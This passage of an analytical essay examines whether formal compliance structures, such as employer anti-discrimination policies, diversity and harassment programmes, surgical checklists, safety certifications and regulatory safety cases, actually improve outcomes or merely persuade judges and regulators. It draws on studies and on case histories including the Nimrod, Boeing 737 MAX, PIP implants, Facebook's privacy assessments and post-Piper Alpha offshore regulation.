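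Krieger and colleagues think deference works as a mental shortcut. They trace it to an assumption in American case law that businesses act rationally and that discrimination is an aberration. In *Furnco Construction v. Waters* (1978), the Supreme Court observed that people seldom act arbitrarily, "especially in a business setting". A judge who shares this view may reason that rational, fair employers have formal procedures, that this employer has them, and that it therefore probably did not discriminate. The argument fails because an unfair employer can have formal procedures too. The researchers think the judge may never spell the argument out, because the mere mention of a familiar procedure brings fairness to mind.

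They also argue that it matters less than it seems whether a policy persuaded the judge or was cited to support a decision already made, because either way the ruling gives other employers a reason to adopt a policy and no reason to find out if it works. That is right about employers' incentives, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to correct the judges. If deference to policies leads to wrong decisions, more careful judges would decide some cases differently, but if judges cite the policies only to support decisions already made, more care would change their opinions and not the results.

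Opinions also cover only some complaints, since most discrimination charges never lead to one, often because the parties settle. A lawyer may turn away a woman who did not use her employer's complaint procedure, expecting a court to hold that against her, and her case will not appear in any sample of opinions. The researchers believe that their estimates therefore understate the harm to employees in general. However, employers may also settle cases they would have lost because they know their procedures would not withstand scrutiny, and those cases are missing too.

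### The illusion of fairness

Experiments can test cause more directly, because the researcher decides who learns about a policy. *Presumed Fair* (Kaiser, Major and colleagues, 2013) reported six experiments on an "illusion of fairness". The researchers proposed that when white people and men learn that an organisation has a diversity programme, they think the organisation treats minorities and women more fairly, even when the evidence suggests otherwise.

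In the first experiment, 245 white American adults read about a fictional investment company. Some saw its diversity statement, and others saw a mission statement with similar wording but no commitment to diversity. Some then learned that the company had promoted 28 per cent of its white staff but 10 per cent of its minority staff. Others learned that it had promoted 25 per cent of each, and the rest saw no figures. Everyone read about a Black employee who was suing for discrimination. The diversity statement raised the company's average score for fairness towards minorities from 4.33 to 4.63 on a seven-point scale.

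The statement's effect was small, and among people who had seen the unequal promotion figures it was not statistically significant on its own. The figures had a much larger effect. People who learned that promotions were equal rated the company 5.25, compared with 3.88 among those who learned that they were unequal. These participants were told the figures, but a judge in a real case may have only the statement.

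Later experiments gave participants stronger evidence of unfairness. In one, 66 white men looked at 40 job applicants, half of them women, with qualifications matched exactly between the sexes. The company shortlisted seven men and three women. Half the participants had read that its managers took a course called "Fostering Women's Success", while the other half had read that the course was called "Fostering Employee Success". Those who had read about the women's course thought the company fairer to women and were less willing to side with women who sued it.

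In another experiment, 39 white male students saw pay records in which equally qualified women earned 81 per cent of what men earned. They correctly remembered that the women earned less. Yet students who read that the company had a diversity statement and encouraged its managers to take diversity training rated the likelihood of sex discrimination at 6.85 out of 10, compared with 8.53 among those who read about a company without this programme. The programme seems to have changed how the students interpreted the pay gap.

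The researchers also had participants read a shortened newspaper article about a real lawsuit, in which women accused the drug company Novartis of denying them equal pay and promotions. Some versions included one sentence saying that *Working Mother* magazine had named Novartis among the 100 best companies for ten years running. Men who saw that sentence rated the validity of the women's claim at 4.22 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.87 for men who did not. A lawyer for Novartis had mentioned the award, although it did not bear on whether these women had been paid fairly.

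None of the participants in these studies was acting as a judge. They read a page or two, heard no opposing lawyers and did not have to give reasons. A judge has more time and must consider both sides, which might weaken the illusion, although the *Leopold* opinion suggests that opposing argument does not always remove it. The participants were closer to jurors, and Kaiser and colleagues note that everyone in the first five experiments was eligible for jury service. Several of the samples were also small.

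The illusion also affects people whom discrimination harms. *It's fair for us*, a follow-up by Brady, Kaiser and colleagues, found that women also judged a company fairer to women if it offered diversity training, even when its hiring decisions put women at a disadvantage. They were also less supportive of a lawsuit against it. An employee who reacts this way may never bring a claim, so a structure can discourage complaints before any court considers the structure itself.

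### Where the law tells judges to look at structures

In harassment cases, the employer's procedures can be part of the legal test. The Supreme Court first considered their role in *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986). A bank argued that it could not be liable for a supervisor's harassment because it had a policy against discrimination and a grievance procedure that the employee had not used. The Court rejected the argument that simply having the policy and procedure protected the bank. The procedure apparently required her to complain first to her supervisor, the man she was accusing.

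The defence that the Court created twelve years later in *Faragher* and *Ellerth* applies when a supervisor has created a hostile working environment but has not taken a formal step against the employee, such as dismissing or demoting her. The employer must prove both that it took reasonable care and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the available remedies. Showing that she never used the complaint procedure will normally satisfy the second requirement.

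The Court wanted to give employers a reason to stop harassment before it became serious. If employers were liable whatever they did, they would gain less by building a good complaint system. The defence rewards them for building one, but it rewards the right employers only if courts can tell good systems from bad ones.

Kaiser and colleagues object that courts assume a complaint would have solved the problem, without evidence that complaint procedures work. The criticism applies most clearly to the second requirement. An employee who stays silent because she expects retaliation may look unreasonable to a judge who assumes the procedure works as written. But the Court did not accept the paperwork in *Faragher*. Boca Raton had a policy against harassment but had never given it to its lifeguards, including the plaintiff. Nor did the policy assure employees that they could bypass a harassing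 supervisor. The Court held that the city had not taken reasonable care, and the plaintiff won. The policy in *Leopold*, as Krieger and colleagues describe it, also gave employees no way to bypass the supervisor, yet that employer won less than two years later.

Under Title VII, a jury can award punitive damages in addition to compensation if an employer acted with malice or reckless indifference to an employee's legal rights. In *Kolstad v. American Dental Association* (1999), the Supreme Court held that an employer does not owe punitive damages for a manager's discriminatory decision if the decision went against the employer's good-faith efforts to comply with Title VII. The employee can still recover compensation. However, if a court accepts a written policy as proof of good faith, an employer can avoid punitive damages just by adopting one. The Fourth Circuit declined to go that far in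 *Lowery v. Circuit City Stores* (2000), where it treated a written policy as relevant but not sufficient.

These rulings cannot explain most of the rise in deference, because *Faragher* and *Ellerth* came in June 1998 and *Kolstad* a year later, near the end of the sample period. They also do not explain why Edelman and colleagues found that judges deferred more often in disparate-treatment cases, where the legal test does not directly concern an employer's policies, than in hostile-work-environment cases, where it often does.

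Lawyers' behaviour may explain part of this difference. According to Krieger and colleagues, experienced lawyers for harassment victims know they must challenge the employer's procedures, so they gather evidence about how those procedures worked. Many lawyers in disparate-treatment cases do not realise that a policy can hurt their client even though it is not formally at issue. Structures may therefore receive more scrutiny when their adequacy is an explicit legal question, with the burden of proof on the employer, than when it is not formally at issue.

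In some later harassment cases, courts have looked beyond the written policy. In *Clark v. United Parcel Service* (2005), the Sixth Circuit, which had decided *Grubb* two decades earlier, said that courts must examine whether a policy was effective in practice. Its minimum requirements for an effective policy included a way to bypass a harassing supervisor and a duty on supervisors to report harassment. In *Minarsky v. Susquehanna County* (2018), a secretary had not reported her supervisor's harassment for several years, and a trial judge ruled for the county, which had a written policy. But the county already knew of the supervisor's behaviour towards other women and had done little more than reprimand him, so the Third Circuit sent the case back for a jury to decide whether the policy had worked and whether the secretary's silence was reasonable.

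## Do policies, training and checklists change outcomes?

A judge can reasonably infer fairness from a grievance procedure if employers with such procedures treat people more fairly. They might do so because the procedure improves their conduct, or because fair employers are more likely to have one. Either explanation supports the judge's inference, since she only needs to estimate how likely it is that this employer discriminated. But a legislature that wants to require the procedure needs it to improve conduct, because the requirement would also apply to unfair employers.

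### Diversity programmes and promotion

Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, followed 708 private American workplaces from 1971 to 2002. They used employers' yearly federal reports on the race and sex of their workforce, and asked personnel managers when each workplace had adopted any of seven kinds of diversity programme. This let them compare who held management jobs before and after each programme began.

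White men's share of those jobs fell from 81 to 61 per cent in the average workplace over the period, so a simple before-and-after comparison would make almost any programme look effective. The researchers used a fixed-effects model, which compares each workplace with itself at other times and adjusts for changes that affected all workplaces in a given year. They also controlled for factors such as size, lawsuits and the local labour force.

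Three of the programmes make somebody responsible for progress. An affirmative action plan sets yearly goals for hiring and promotion, a diversity committee brings together people from several departments to oversee progress, and some employers appoint full-time diversity staff. The others train managers about bias, rate managers on their diversity record, or offer networking or mentoring to women and minorities. The table gives Kalev and colleagues' estimates of how each programme changed the odds that a manager belonged to a given group.

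| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | no clear change | +4% |
| Mentoring | no clear change | +24% | no clear change |
| Networking | +8% | no clear change | −9% |
| Diversity ratings of managers | +6% | no clear change | −8% |
| Diversity training | no clear change | −7% | no clear change |

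Even the best results are modest in absolute terms. After an average employer created a diversity committee, black women's share of management rose from 1.4 to 1.8 per cent. In a workplace with 87 managers, which is roughly what the sample's averages imply, that increase is a third of one manager. White women's share rose from 23.0 to 26.2 per cent, an increase of about three managers.

Diversity training was more common than the programmes that worked best. By 2002, 39 per cent of the workplaces had training, 19 per cent had a committee and 11 per cent had full-time diversity staff. An employer that cited its training in court would have been relying on one of the least effective programmes in the study.

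The researchers also counted formal personnel policies, such as written promotion guidelines, job descriptions and performance evaluations. Each additional policy was associated with a fall of about 1.5 per cent in the odds for black women and black men, and no clear change for white women. Courts encounter these practices more often than diversity programmes, and many people assume they restrain favouritism. Kalev and colleagues suggest that formal rules may instead raise a job's educational requirements above what the work needs.

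The main weakness of the study is that employers chose when to adopt a programme. A new chief executive who cares about diversity might appoint a committee and promote more women in the same year, and the committee would appear to have caused the promotions. The researchers looked for signs that workplaces were already changing two or three years before adoption, and they repeated the analysis using only workplaces that eventually adopted the programme. The results held up. These checks make this alternative explanation less likely, but only random assignment could rule it out. Workforce figures are also an imperfect measure of fairness.

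### Harassment training and complaint procedures

By the time the Supreme Court gave employers credit for complaint procedures in 1998, 95 per cent of companies already had one for sexual harassment, but there was little sign that the procedures had reduced harassment. In a 1980 survey, when training and complaint procedures were almost unknown, 42 per cent of women working for the federal government said they had experienced at least one of six kinds of harassment in the previous two years. By 1987 three-quarters of federal workers had received training, but the share of women reporting harassment was still 42 per cent, and in 1994 it was 44 per cent.

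Dobbin and Kalev (2019), in *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs*, looked for effects of these programmes in 805 companies between 1971 and 2002. Harassment is hard to count, partly because a good programme may encourage more women to report it. So they used women's share of management as an indirect measure, reasoning that harassment often drives women out of their jobs.

After companies introduced grievance procedures, the share of managers who were Asian-American women fell, and the shares of white, black and Hispanic women did not clearly change. The shares of white, black and Asian-American women all rose after companies introduced training that taught managers to notice harassment and intervene. White women's share fell after companies introduced training for all employees, which usually consisted of a list of forbidden acts and their punishments. Dobbin and Kalev think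 men resent being treated as suspects. In some laboratory studies, the men most inclined to harass scored worse after this kind of training.

The results also depended on how many women were already in management. Where women held fewer than 6.7 per cent of management jobs, the shares held by black, Hispanic and Asian-American women all fell after employers introduced a grievance procedure. Where women held more than 37.5 per cent, Hispanic women's share rose and the losses for the other two groups disappeared. Dobbin and Kalev argue that women managers are more willing to believe a complaint. White women, however, gained most from manager training where there were few women in management, which the researchers attribute to a backlash from men once white women become numerous. Together these explanations could fit many patterns, because women managers are allies in one and a perceived threat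 in the other. The overall contrast between training for managers and training for all employees is a more reliable finding.

A company may introduce a grievance procedure because harassment is getting worse, and women may be leaving because of the harassment, so the study does not show that grievance procedures cause harm. But it also gives courts no reason to assume that complaining would have helped. In a survey of federal workers that Dobbin and Kalev cite, 66 per cent of women who filed complaints faced retaliation, so an employee who stays silent may be right to distrust her employer's procedure.

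### Surgical checklists

Deaths and infections are easier to count than discrimination. The World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist requires the operating team to pause before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. At each pause, team members confirm aloud details such as the patient's identity, any allergies and whether they have given antibiotics.

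*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries, comparing 3,733 patients before its introduction with 3,955 afterwards. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the share with a major complication fell from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent.

Before the checklist arrived, five of the eight hospitals had a stated policy of routinely giving preventive antibiotics in the operating room. The records show that, on average, these five gave them at the right time to 69 per cent of the patients who needed them, compared with 30 per cent at the other three. The policy was therefore a useful sign of a hospital's practice, but an unreliable one, because one of the five managed only 25 per cent, less than two of the hospitals without the policy.

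A much larger test followed in Ontario. The province's health ministry announced that from July 2010 hospitals would have to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist, and all of them soon adopted one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 100,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the months before adoption with a similar number afterwards. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant.

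One explanation is that Ontario's surgical teams completed the form without doing what it described. Haynes and colleagues had required every hospital to have a local leader and management support, and they visited each one. Ontario did not require team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some educational programme. After June 2010 the hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98 per cent of operations, which is hard to believe. The patient-safety expert Lucian Leape wrote an editorial about the study, and The Hospitalist published a news report on it titled *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

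Alternatively, the earlier study may have exaggerated the benefit. It had no comparison hospitals, so anything else that improved during the year would have made the checklist look more effective. Staff also knew that researchers were studying them, and people often work more carefully when watched. Haynes and colleagues found that the results did not depend on whether an observer was in the room, but every team knew about the project. At one hospital, complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent, while the share of patients who received all six of the safety measures tracked rose only from 94.1 to 94.2 per cent, so those measures cannot explain the improvement there. Better teamwork, which the checklist was also supposed to encourage, could explain it, as could chance.

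Selective publication may have made checklists look even better. In Ontario, complications fell significantly at six hospitals and rose significantly at three. Among 101 hospitals, chance would produce about five such changes. Any of the six could have published an impressive study of its own checklist, and the other three would have had little desire to publish.

The Ontario result, however, is compatible with anything from a 20 per cent fall in the odds of death to a 3 per cent rise, so it does not show that checklists are useless. It rules out the near-halving of deaths that Haynes and colleagues reported, at least for checklists introduced in this way. A smaller benefit would still matter, since the observed fall in deaths, if real, amounts to about 60 lives among the operations in the second period.

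Urbach and colleagues noted in 2014 that no randomised trial had yet shown the checklist to work. The following year, Arvid Haugen and colleagues published one from two Norwegian hospitals, which introduced the checklist to different surgical departments in random order. The complication rate fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent. The studies suggest that a checklist can make surgery safer, but that mandating one may achieve much less. Nobody could have told from Ontario's compliance figures alone whether the checklist had made surgery safer, because nearly every hospital reported near-perfect compliance.

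### Certified safety management systems

The best evidence for process comes from workplace injuries. OHSAS 18001 was a voluntary international standard for managing health and safety at work, and a company could have an outside firm certify that it met the standard. It required certain procedures but did not set a maximum injury rate.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, asked whether certified workplaces were safer. The working-paper version, *Do Management System Standards Indicate Superior Performance?*, combines records from some of the world's largest certifiers with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. A summary by Bureau Veritas, a certifier, titled *Harvard study shows health safety management systems make safer workplace*, reports that safer organisations were more likely to seek certification.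 The summary also credits the systems with making workplaces safer, a claim in which Bureau Veritas has a commercial interest.

The effect of certification is easy to confuse with differences that existed before it. Suppose certified factories have 3 injuries a year per 100 workers and uncertified factories have 5. If the certified factories already had a rate of 3.5 before they applied, and nothing else changed, then 1.5 of the 2-point gap existed beforehand and certification accounts for only the remaining 0.5.

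If a government made certification compulsory, a certificate would no longer distinguish the careful factories, and only the 0.5-point improvement would be left. Even that could shrink if reluctant managers did the minimum.

Some evidence counts against the idea that results are weak because organisations adopt these measures reluctantly. Urbach and colleagues found that Ontario hospitals that adopted the checklist early did no better than those that waited for the deadline. Kalev and colleagues likewise found no extra benefit among employers that adopted diversity programmes first. But the date of adoption is a crude measure of enthusiasm, since some organisations may have adopted early only because their lawyers were more cautious.

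Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, also found a benefit. They studied 211 certified manufacturers listed on US stock markets and compared each company's results with an estimate of what they would have been without certification. Safety improved after certification, and improved more where production was complex and a fault in one part could quickly spread to others. This is encouraging for hazardous industries, where planning ought to matter most. But sales growth, productivity and profits improved too. Certification seems unlikely to have caused all of that, and some of these companies may have been getting better managers. Some smaller studies of certified companies have found no reduction in injuries.

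### Which features go with better results

Making someone responsible for the result has the broadest support in the employment data. Mentoring raised the odds for black women by about 35 per cent in workplaces with an affirmative action plan, a committee or diversity staff, but had no clear effect on them elsewhere. Diversity training also did more for white women where one of these structures existed. The likely reason is that people put production targets ahead of a shared goal when it is nobody's main job.

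The study by Kalev and colleagues does not show how much power the responsible person needs. Federal rules require an affirmative action officer to have authority, resources and access to top management, but the study recorded only whether a plan or post existed. It cites earlier research by Edelman and Stephen Petterson, in which equal opportunity departments did not increase diversity on their own. They did so by expanding recruitment programmes aimed at women and minorities. Ontario's hospitals also typically had a named person, often an operating-room nurse, who recorded whether each team had completed the surgical checklist, which is not the same as having the authority to stop an operation. It is reasonable to think that authority matters, but none of these studies tested it directly.

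The evidence on measured goals is more mixed. In a study of 3,091 federal contractors, the economist Jonathan Leonard found that employers' hiring goals had positive effects, even though almost no employer reached them. Yet affirmative action plans must contain such goals, and they produced smaller gains than diversity committees, which need not set any.

What an organisation measures also matters. Ontario counted completed checklists, and hospitals completed them. At one hospital in the 2009 study, no patient received all six safety measures either before or after the checklist was introduced, so a regulator tracking the share of patients who received all six would have seen no progress. But the share who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30 to 96 per cent, and the rate of surgical wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 per cent.

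A procedure can hardly prevent harm if nobody follows it, but it is hard to measure how much following it helps. At a Dutch hospital that made the checklist mandatory, teams completed it fully in only 39 per cent of operations, which is good evidence that a mandate does not guarantee use. Urbach and colleagues report that the odds of death fell by 77 per cent for patients whose checklists were fully completed and did not fall for the rest. But a team rushing to save a dying patient is more likely to skip the form, so the patients with incomplete checklists were probably already sicker. The difference in deaths is therefore weak evidence of how many lives full use would save.

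Outside pressure also went with better results in the employment study. Signing a federal contract, which brings a duty to write an affirmative action plan, did not by itself increase diversity in management. The odds of being a manager rose by about 8 per cent for white women and black men after a federal compliance review, and they rose for all three groups after a discrimination lawsuit. After diversity training began, the odds for white women fell by about 9 per cent among employers without federal contracts but rose by about 11 per cent among contractors. Perhaps managers take a programme more seriously when an official may ask about it. However, agencies do not choose workplaces for review at random, and an employer that has just lost a lawsuit has reasons to promote more women whether or not its programmes work.

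## What happened when safety regulators relied on a company's own evidence?

Officials usually have to judge a company's safety programme from evidence that the company gathered or paid someone else to gather. That evidence was favourable before the loss of a British military aircraft in 2006, two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, a fraud over breast implants and the scandal over Facebook users' data. Inquiries, lawsuits and records requests later revealed much of what the checkers had looked at.

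### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2002, Britain began to require a safety case for its military aircraft. Engineers had to find and deal with potentially catastrophic hazards before these caused an accident. The engineers concluded that the Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft that had flown for about 30 years, was acceptably safe to operate.

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, fuel had touched a very hot surface in a part of the aircraft that the crew could not reach and that had no fire protection. The official inquiry's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the hazard partly to an air-conditioning system added in about 1979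 and refuelling equipment fitted in about 1989. An air-conditioning duct had burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, while work on the safety case was still under way.

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, drew up the first two phases of the safety case, and a Ministry of Defence project team completed it in 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. None of the three recognised how serious the fire hazard was, and it was discovered only because an aircraft burned.

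The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry, which reported in October 2009. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his conclusion that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because of its long record, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. But 30 years of flying is weak evidence about a rare kind of fire, and the refuelling equipment had been on the aircraft for only about half that time.

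The inquiry criticised ten people by name. It held BAE substantially responsible for the failed safety case and partly blamed QinetiQ. By that December, the ministry had accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations (Haddon-Cave, 2009). These included an independent military airworthiness authority and a new approach to safety cases, so Britain kept safety cases but reformed them.

### The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

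The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates part of its certification work to manufacturers' employees, who check designs on its behalf while the manufacturers pay their salaries. In March 2017 the FAA certified that the design of the first aircraft in the 737 MAX family met its safety rules.

The MAX had new flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor, and faulty readings from that sensor triggered it on flights in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct an unwanted activation within about four seconds, but in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic.

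The crashes prompted an 18-month congressional investigation. The final report, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), found that several of the employees who acted for the FAA had known about the slow response and had not told the agency. According to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, the report also said that Boeing withheld crucial information from its customers and the FAA, and concealed MCAS from pilots.

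The investigators also concluded that the FAA had failed in its oversight. Republicans on the committee called the report partisan. But Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial. Shareholders also sued Boeing's directors over how the board had monitored safety.

In December 2020, Congress passed a reform law that kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf. The law also bars their managers from interfering with that work and requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS.

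### PIP breast implants and TÜV Rheinland

In the European Union, a breast implant manufacturer needed approval from a notified body, a private certifier that a national government had authorised but the manufacturer chose and paid. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, chose TÜV Rheinland of Germany. National Law Review's *European Court of Justice to Clarify Device Liability of Notified Bodies* lists TÜV Rheinland's tasks as auditing PIP's quality system, examining the implant's design and monitoring the product after sale. TÜV Rheinland's approval certified that PIP had an acceptable design and a system for making implants to that design.

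PIP was in fact filling implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland announced its audits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the auditors arrived. After surgeons reported that the implants ruptured unusually often, the French medicines regulator inspected the factory in 2010 and discovered the fraud. PIP became insolvent, and a French court later convicted its founder of fraud.

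Since PIP could no longer pay damages, women who had received the implants sued the certifier, TÜV Rheinland. Elisabeth Schmitt, who received hers in Germany in 2008, claimed €40,000. She had the implants removed after the fraud emerged, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017). She argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that it was not using approved silicone.

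The EU court held that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check a manufacturer's business records. Irish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity* reports that it must act when it has evidence that a device may not comply. However, a notified body that never examines the devices or the records is unlikely to come across such evidence.

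In *Product Liability Alerter on Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, Palmer and Campbell (2017) explain that the European Court of Justice (ECJ) recognised the certifier's role as protecting patients and left national courts to decide whether a certifier that fails in that role owes them compensation. DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017) overstated the ruling by reporting that the court had found TÜV Rheinland not responsible. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim later that year. In France, the Court of Cassation quashed a judgment that had cleared TÜV Rheinland in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found the company negligent in 2021. EU legislators adopted a regulation in 2017 that requires unannounced audits at least once every five years.

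### The assessments of Facebook's privacy programme

In 2012, Facebook settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had deceived users about their privacy. The settlement order required it to run a comprehensive privacy programme "reasonably designed" to address the risks of its products and protect users' information. An outside professional had to assess the programme every two years, and Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to do this.

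PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls worked well enough in the two years to February 2017 to give "reasonable assurance" that they protected users' information. But Facebook had learned in late 2015 that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained its users' data. Journalists and a former employee of the consultancy, rather than PwC's assessment, brought this to public attention in March 2018, and Facebook eventually disclosed that up to 87 million people were affected.

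PwC judged Facebook's controls against the privacy programme "set forth in Management's Assertion", according to the wording quoted in MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers*. PwC therefore assessed only whether Facebook ran the programme that Facebook had described. PwC (2018) lists its methods as inquiry, observation and inspection in the assessment itself, which became public after a records request. An assessor can use all three methods honestly without finding out what outside developers did with the data they received.

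Shortly after the scandal broke, MIT Technology Review's *A 2017 data audit said Facebook's practices were A-OK* pointed out that nobody knew whether Facebook had told PwC, its assessor, about Cambridge Analytica. Either PwC lacked a crucial fact, or it knew about the episode and still thought Facebook's controls were effective, in which case the standard it applied was at fault.

In 2019 the FTC imposed a $5 billion penalty and a new 20-year order on Facebook. The FTC now has to approve the assessor, who must gather independent evidence and may not rely mainly on management's statements. Protti (2021), then one of Facebook's privacy chiefs, notes in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* that the assessor must also identify gaps. The first assessment under the order identified some. MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*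 reports that an FTC spokeswoman declined to say what, if anything, the agency would do about them.

### What went wrong in each case

The Nimrod's safety case failed mainly because its authors set out to show that the aircraft was safe, which they already believed. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes Haddon-Cave's reminder that safety cases "are about managing risk, not assuming safety". Financial motives alone cannot explain the failure, because the ministry's own team shared the assumption and the ministry's crews flew in the aircraft. Hiring an independent adviser did not help.

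Boeing, PIP and Facebook all employed or paid the people who checked them, so a checker who reported bad news risked a career or a client. But a government auditor who announced each visit to PIP and then read the quality manual would probably have been fooled too. A separate weakness was that TÜV Rheinland reviewed PIP's system and files without testing the implants on sale. PwC likewise examined Facebook's controls more closely than what happened to the data.

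PIP also deliberately deceived its certifier, and Boeing withheld facts from the FAA. Even in the Nimrod case, Haddon-Cave found that BAE had failed to tell the ministry how many hazards it had left unresolved. Penalties for false or misleading statements suit such conduct, but they would not have corrected the sincere belief that the Nimrod was safe.

Edelman's account of symbolic compliance fits the Facebook case best. The FTC's order used broad terms, there was no agreed measure of privacy, and a professional firm turned the duty into controls it could review. The FTC received favourable assessments for years, but after the scandal it investigated and rewrote the order rather than adopting Facebook's idea of compliance. The Nimrod's engineers also produced a largely symbolic document, but no court or regulator turned their approach into a legal standard.

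The PIP case hardly fits the pattern of companies filling a vague law with their own meaning. The rule was clear, because PIP had to use the gel specified in its approved design. Anyone with a laboratory could have tested an implant, but a good test is little use if nobody has a duty to run it. The problem at Boeing was also different, because information failed to reach the regulator.

### Disasters are a biased sample

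These cases are well known because something went badly wrong. Imagine 1,000 machines, each with an approved safety document. For 900 of them the document is sound, and each machine's yearly chance of a disaster is 1 in 10,000. For the other 100 the document is worthless, and the chance is 1 in 100. Over ten years, the 900 machines would have about one disaster on average, and the 100 would have about ten. Investigators would then find a worthless document behind about ten of every 11 disasters, even though nine in ten documents were sound.

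Investigators also know that a disaster followed, so a warning such as the Nimrod's burst duct looks clearer to them than it did at the time. A fair test of safety documents has to include organisations that did not have a disaster. Britain's offshore oil industry offers the best chance to do this.

### Britain's offshore regime after Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, exploded on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. British offshore rules had until then been detailed and prescriptive. Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp say in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?* that these rules encouraged companies to comply with the letter of the regulations instead of assessing the risks of each workplace. After a public inquiry under Lord Cullen, the government transferred offshore safety regulation to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). New regulations required a safety case for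 every installation, and after November 1995 it was illegal to operate an installation unless HSE had accepted its safety case.

HSE published *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) while it was still assessing the safety cases operators had submitted. By March 1995 its assessors had raised 588 issues that would or might block acceptance. In response, operators made or promised physical changes. One replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform, and another agreed to add heat protection to the routes to a rig's lifeboats. The owner of a third installation, who had failed to show that its risks were tolerable, withdrew the safety case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain. This is good evidence that safety cases can lead to real safety improvements when a regulator reads them critically.

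The evidence on risk is weaker. HSE took 13 safety cases in which the operators had estimated the danger before and after planned improvements. Expected deaths across these installations fell from 4 to 1.19 a year:

(4 − 1.19) / 4 ≈ 70 per cent

Three older platforms accounted for 82 per cent of the fall. On one, from 1978, the calculated yearly risk of death for someone always on board dropped from 3.9 to 0.83 in 1,000. But these figures were the companies' own forecasts, taken from the documents whose value was in question. HSE warned that the improvements had several causes, including commercial upgrades and other reactions to Piper Alpha.

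Researchers from Aberdeen University also surveyed the industry for HSE. Nine of 21 companies said the regulations had directly influenced their systems for managing safety, while most of the others credited Lord Cullen's report. Among 1,102 offshore workers, 72 per cent said the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that someone was managing the risks. But almost a quarter of them thought a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE to the company, so the workers' confidence is poor evidence of how safe they were.

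Acheampong and colleagues studied an actual outcome, leaks of oil and gas, which can cause fires and explosions. After adjusting for features such as an installation's age and location, they found that leaks fell by 3.2 to 3.6 per cent a year between 1995 and 2011, or about 40 to 45 per cent over the 16 years. The study does not establish that the regulations caused this drop, because it had no data from before the regime began and no comparison group. The trend is also no longer statistically significant once the model includes the oil price.

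The researchers also estimated each year separately. Leaks stayed within about 10 per cent of their 1995 level until 2005. Estimates for the next five years were 26 to 42 per cent lower, although not all of these differences were statistically significant. The estimate for 2011 is nearly five times the 1995 level, which looks like a problem with the data. If safety cases reduced leaks, most of the reduction came only after a decade. The government amended the regulations in 2005, so the later version may have worked better, or something else may have changed.

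Some critics saw no benefit in the regime. In an article for *Times Higher Education*, Woolfson argued that the rate of deaths and serious injuries had not improved significantly since Piper Alpha, and accused the industry of "massaging" its injury statistics. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson points out that ordinary workplace injuries, such as falls, are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. This weakens Woolfson's criticism, but it also means that a good injury record could not have shown that the regime worked.

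### The dispute over safety cases

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the best-known critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that they encourage confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. She wanted them to look for ways it could fail instead. She also claimed that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates than other industries.

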